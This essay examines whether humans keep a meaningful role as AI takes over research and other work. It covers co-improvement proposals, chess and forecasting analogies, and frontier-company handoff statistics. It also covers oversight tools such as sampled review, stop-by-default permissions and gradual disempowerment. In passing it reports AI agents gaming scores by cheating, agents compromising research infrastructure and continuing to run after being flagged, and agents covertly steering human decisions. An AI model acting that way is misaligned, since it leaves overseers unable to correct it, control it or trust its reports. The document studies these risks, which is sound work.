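Supporters of voluntary cooperation, such as Peterson and colleagues, think people need only agree on rules that let them live by different values. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues similarly that the task is to find principles for AI that people widely accept as fair, not to discover the true morality.

This works well when relatives phone the hospital. Each patient can decide what the agents may say and to whom, and nobody has to agree on how private an illness should be. It also avoids much of the trouble with voting, because the group decides fewer questions together and so has fewer chances to contradict itself.

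Even if each patient can choose, the hospital needs one rule for deciding which of two patients gets the only available kidney. People disagree about whether that rule should favour the sickest patient, the youngest or the one who has waited longest. With three options and no agreement, Arrow's theorem applies again. List and Pettit say that an association deciding the terms of its own constitution also faces the problem they describe.

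In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) also want AI systems to coordinate different values instead of adopting a single set. They acknowledge that somebody must still decide which groups to include and how much weight to give each, and that data alone cannot settle those questions. The rules approach therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The approach is more convincing when people can have different outcomes than when they must share one.

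People are also likely to get some of the rules wrong at first, whichever method they use to choose them. They will need enough power to change the rules later, and they could lose that power if competition pushes them out of the system's work.

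## Do people keep a real part as AI improves?

Competition tends to push people out of a mixed system once it works as well without them. Licklider expected his partnership of people and computers to end eventually, and Kaplan thinks people can keep up with his agents for only a few more years. Two researchers at Meta argue that developers can choose to keep people involved, and that AI research would be faster and safer if they did.

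### Research done together

In *self-improvement*, an AI system does its own research and builds its successors without people. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose *co-improvement* instead. Developers would train AI specifically to do research with people, and each side would make the other better at it. The proposal sets goals for each research activity, including these:

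| Activity | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Define goals, identify current failures and suggest unexplored directions |
| Building benchmarks | Decide what a test should measure, then build and refine it |
| Devising methods | Think up new designs, algorithms and training data |
| Designing experiments | Plan the protocol, including which parts of a method to remove to see what they contribute |
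| Running experiments | Write the code and carry out the steps |
| Analysing errors | Study overall scores and individual failures, and use them in the next round |
| Safety | Develop methods, values and constitutions, and test them in the same way |
| Group research | Collect many people's views, structure the debate and find steps they agree on |

Weston and Foerster expect a team of people and AI to find the next breakthrough sooner because the two are currently good at different things. They point out that past breakthroughs often needed both new data and a new method, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a network trained on it. Researchers spent years on such advances and followed many dead ends. Weston and Foerster add that models became good at coding because developers worked on it, and that developers could work on collaboration in the same way.

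The safety argument is that people who take part in every step have more chances to correct the research. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs.

Of these two arguments, the one about speed may stop holding first. It depends on AI still lacking abilities that people have, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people on every measure in the long run. They nevertheless want people to remain "always a necessary" part of decision-making. Developers can choose to include people, but that choice doesn't make people's contribution necessary. Once AI does better research alone than with people, the argument about safety may still hold, but including people will slow the work down.

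### Where human direction still helps

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up on which Weston also worked, measured what people add. An AI agent built ten-task benchmarks for other research agents and revised them over ten rounds. AI judges rejected versions with defects such as leaked answers. The best accepted version was the one on which capable models scored lowest.

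In one benchmark, models had to decide whether researchers had answered reviewers' criticisms of their paper. The table gives three models' scores out of 100. The agent that built the benchmark ran on one of these models, Muse Spark, and the other two had no part in building it.

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
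| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Detailed direction made the benchmark much harder, while a single sentence of direction made little difference for two of the three models. Advice during the work also made a benchmark harder. When progress on another benchmark stalled, the researchers continued the run both with and without three further human instructions. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the version built with the instructions and 88.1 on the version built without them.

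The evidence is limited. The result without direction comes from one run, in which the agent also chose a different subject. Some of the benefit of detailed direction may have come from the sources. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show when human direction stops helping.

Li and colleagues also trained agents to work with users, in four steps:

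1. A model studied records of real people using coding agents, including how vague they were and how often they objected or changed their minds.
2. An AI system played such a user and revealed the requirements of a programming task over several messages.
3. The researchers kept conversations that led a weaker model to score at most 40 per cent and a stronger one at least 70 per cent.
4. The agent being trained wrote the final answer, and the task's original tests determined its reward.

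They compared this with training on the same tasks without conversations. The smaller model had 4 billion parameters and the larger one had 27 billion.

| Measure | Model | Before training | Tasks only | Conversations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming problems solved over several messages | Smaller | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| | Larger | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Software tasks completed with a simulated user | Smaller | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
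| | Larger | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |
| User's correction effort in those software tasks | Smaller | 3.78 | 6.73 | 6.58 |
| | Larger | 2.91 | 2.40 | 3.44 |

The agents trained on conversations solved the most problems, but their users had to correct them more than before the training. This may be because agents that make more progress give users more to comment on. All the users were simulated, and the reward depended only on the final code. The training therefore taught agents the useful skill of working out what a user wanted, but the study did not test whether a real researcher would understand the work or change its direction.

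### What happened to chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as a team. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that working well with the computers had mattered more than the strength of either the players or the computers.

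As chess programs kept improving, the mixed teams lost most of their advantage. A player who overrules a top program today usually chooses a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all games end in draws.

Chess is a reason to doubt any claim that people and AI will always complement each other. But chess has a fixed goal, and developers can test a program over millions of games. In research, somebody has to decide what is worth discovering, which is where direction helped in Li and colleagues' experiment. People have also kept a part in chess by holding tournaments that ban computers, and the ban works because spectators want to watch people play.

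### When adding a person stops helping

Forecasting may follow chess. Professional forecasters did better than AI systems in early comparisons, but their lead may not last. People can still add something even if AI systems draw level. Suppose a person and an AI system forecast percentages, both with a typical error of 10 points, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their forecasts has a typical error of only 7.1 points. If the AI system's error falls to 5 points while the person's stays at 10, the best combination gives the person's forecast a weight of 20 per cent and has an error of 4.5 points, so the person still helps a little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, the best weight for the person is zero. In general, a person's forecast should get some weight only if the correlation is lower than the AI system's typical error divided by the person's, a limit that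 falls as the AI system improves.

People also take time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a process cannot run faster than its slowest stage allows. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for experiments and one for human decisions. Handing the decisions to an AI system that makes them ten times faster would save only 9 per cent of the time. If AI also speeds up the experiments tenfold, the project takes 1.9 weeks with people making the decisions and one week without them. If AI does the work it handles a hundred times faster, giving it the decisions too makes the project about eleven times faster. The benefit of removing people therefore grows as the rest of the work speeds up. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude spends about 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input.

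Comparative advantage, which the Foresight Institute offers as a reason for AIs to keep trading with people, does not guarantee people a role. Suppose an AI system can inspect a house for 50 cents of computing power. Its owner would pay a person at most 50 cents for the same inspection. If explaining the job and checking the result cost 60 cents, the owner would lose money even if the person worked for free.

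### How far the work has moved to AI

AI companies offer the best current test of whether people keep a real part, because they use AI agents heavily and compete closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

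A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. But an agent that completes a task only half the time is not reliable enough to do important work unsupervised.

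In the same evaluation, models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents need detailed direction to build a good benchmark. People still contribute most by deciding what to measure, but they may do so only until AI can do it too. Licklider would have called such a system semi-automatic, because people do whatever the machines can't yet do.

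AI research itself may be speeding up as a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

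Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, divide the *handoff* of AI research into three parts.

- **Doing the work.** Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopts. It "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that agents complete most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve.
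- **Reviewing it.** Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, so people read at most about one in a million.
- **Making decisions.** People still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Companies expect to be able to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

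It could be enough for people to read one record in a million if automated monitors chose the right ones. Li and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on 169 records of AI research in which an agent had cheated to raise its score. Half the records contained at least 264 commands, and typically only one command was part of the cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73 per cent of the cheating commands in each record, and about 30 per cent of the commands it flagged were not part of the cheating. Most of the cheating was artificial, because the researchers had a model insert it into honest work. Still, these results suggest that automated monitors would miss some of the cheating in records that people no longer read.

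### Reducing human checks on a schedule

A company can also reduce human checking in planned stages. For example, an online service in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit might follow a schedule like this.

| Patients | What the physician does | What can happen to an unsafe prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it in advance |
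| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | The physician can correct it, perhaps after treatment has begun |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | The physician may never see it |

Suppose one prescription in 200 is unsafe and the physician recognises every unsafe one she sees. The first 100 prescriptions have a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) of including no unsafe ones, so a perfect first stage would be weak evidence that errors this rare don't occur. The first 500 have only an 8 per cent chance of including none, so the second stage is a much better test.

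Suppose the service later treats 1,000 patients a week and the physician checks 50 of them. Her weekly sample would have a 22 per cent chance of including an unsafe prescription. On average she would take about four and a half weeks to find one, and by then more than 20 patients would have received unsafe prescriptions. At three minutes a case, however, she would work two and a half hours a week instead of the 50 hours needed to check every patient.

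This may be a reasonable tradeoff for acne, especially if the AI system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which would limit the harm however few cases the physician reads. A similar schedule for a more dangerous treatment would need larger samples and should return to full review whenever the company changes the model or the physician finds a serious error.

### The power to stop a system

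In the first stage of the acne schedule, the AI system cannot treat anyone without the physician. By the third stage, she is no longer needed for the work, but she could still protect patients if her findings can suspend the service. Being needed for work is different from having authority over it. The chemist hired by a network of agents in an earlier example was needed for the work but had no power over it. A fire inspector can close a hospital ward, even though he treats no patients and the hospital might run faster without him.

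OpenAI used this kind of authority in July 2026. Help Net Security reports that the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. People could do this without being better researchers than the agents. But authority can be slow to take effect. Pistillo and colleagues describe another incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

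One way to preserve this authority is to make the system stop by default. A hospital could give its agents permission to spend money and use computers for 30 days at a time, and require three named people to renew it. If managers stopped involving those people, the agents would stop when the permission expired. A separate system would have to enforce the limit, since otherwise the agents might renew their own permission.

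The people renewing it might also approve whatever the agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people, 86 per cent of the time, chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They suggest that companies publish a list of decisions agents may never make, such as approving large training runs or releasing models. They also suggest that companies plant flawed proposals and report how many of them people reject. American airports similarly test security staff by showing false images of weapons on their X-ray screens.

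People must also be able to manage without the system if they stop it. In Critch's story of automated companies, people eventually depended on the companies too much to shut them down. A hospital could guard against this by running without its agents for one day every few months, which would keep its staff in practice and test the off switch.

Rules that bind every competitor would reduce the pressure to drop these safeguards. In the earlier example of two companies, each gained 3 or 4 by dropping its board's weekly review, depending on what its rival did. A fine of 5 for dropping the review would make keeping it the better choice in both cases. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

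*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that such rules would last. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if no AI system tries to seize power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by taxes on their wages. People's losses of economic and political influence can also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the law.

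This argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they keep their votes and incomes after they stop working. But younger people have a reason to support pensioners' rights because they expect to grow old themselves, and human officials and police enforce those rights. If AI agents replaced these officials and police, people would be less able to defend any formal authority they still had. This is a reason to keep people longest in the jobs that enforce decisions, such as those in courts, the police and the control of computing power, even if AI could do them faster.
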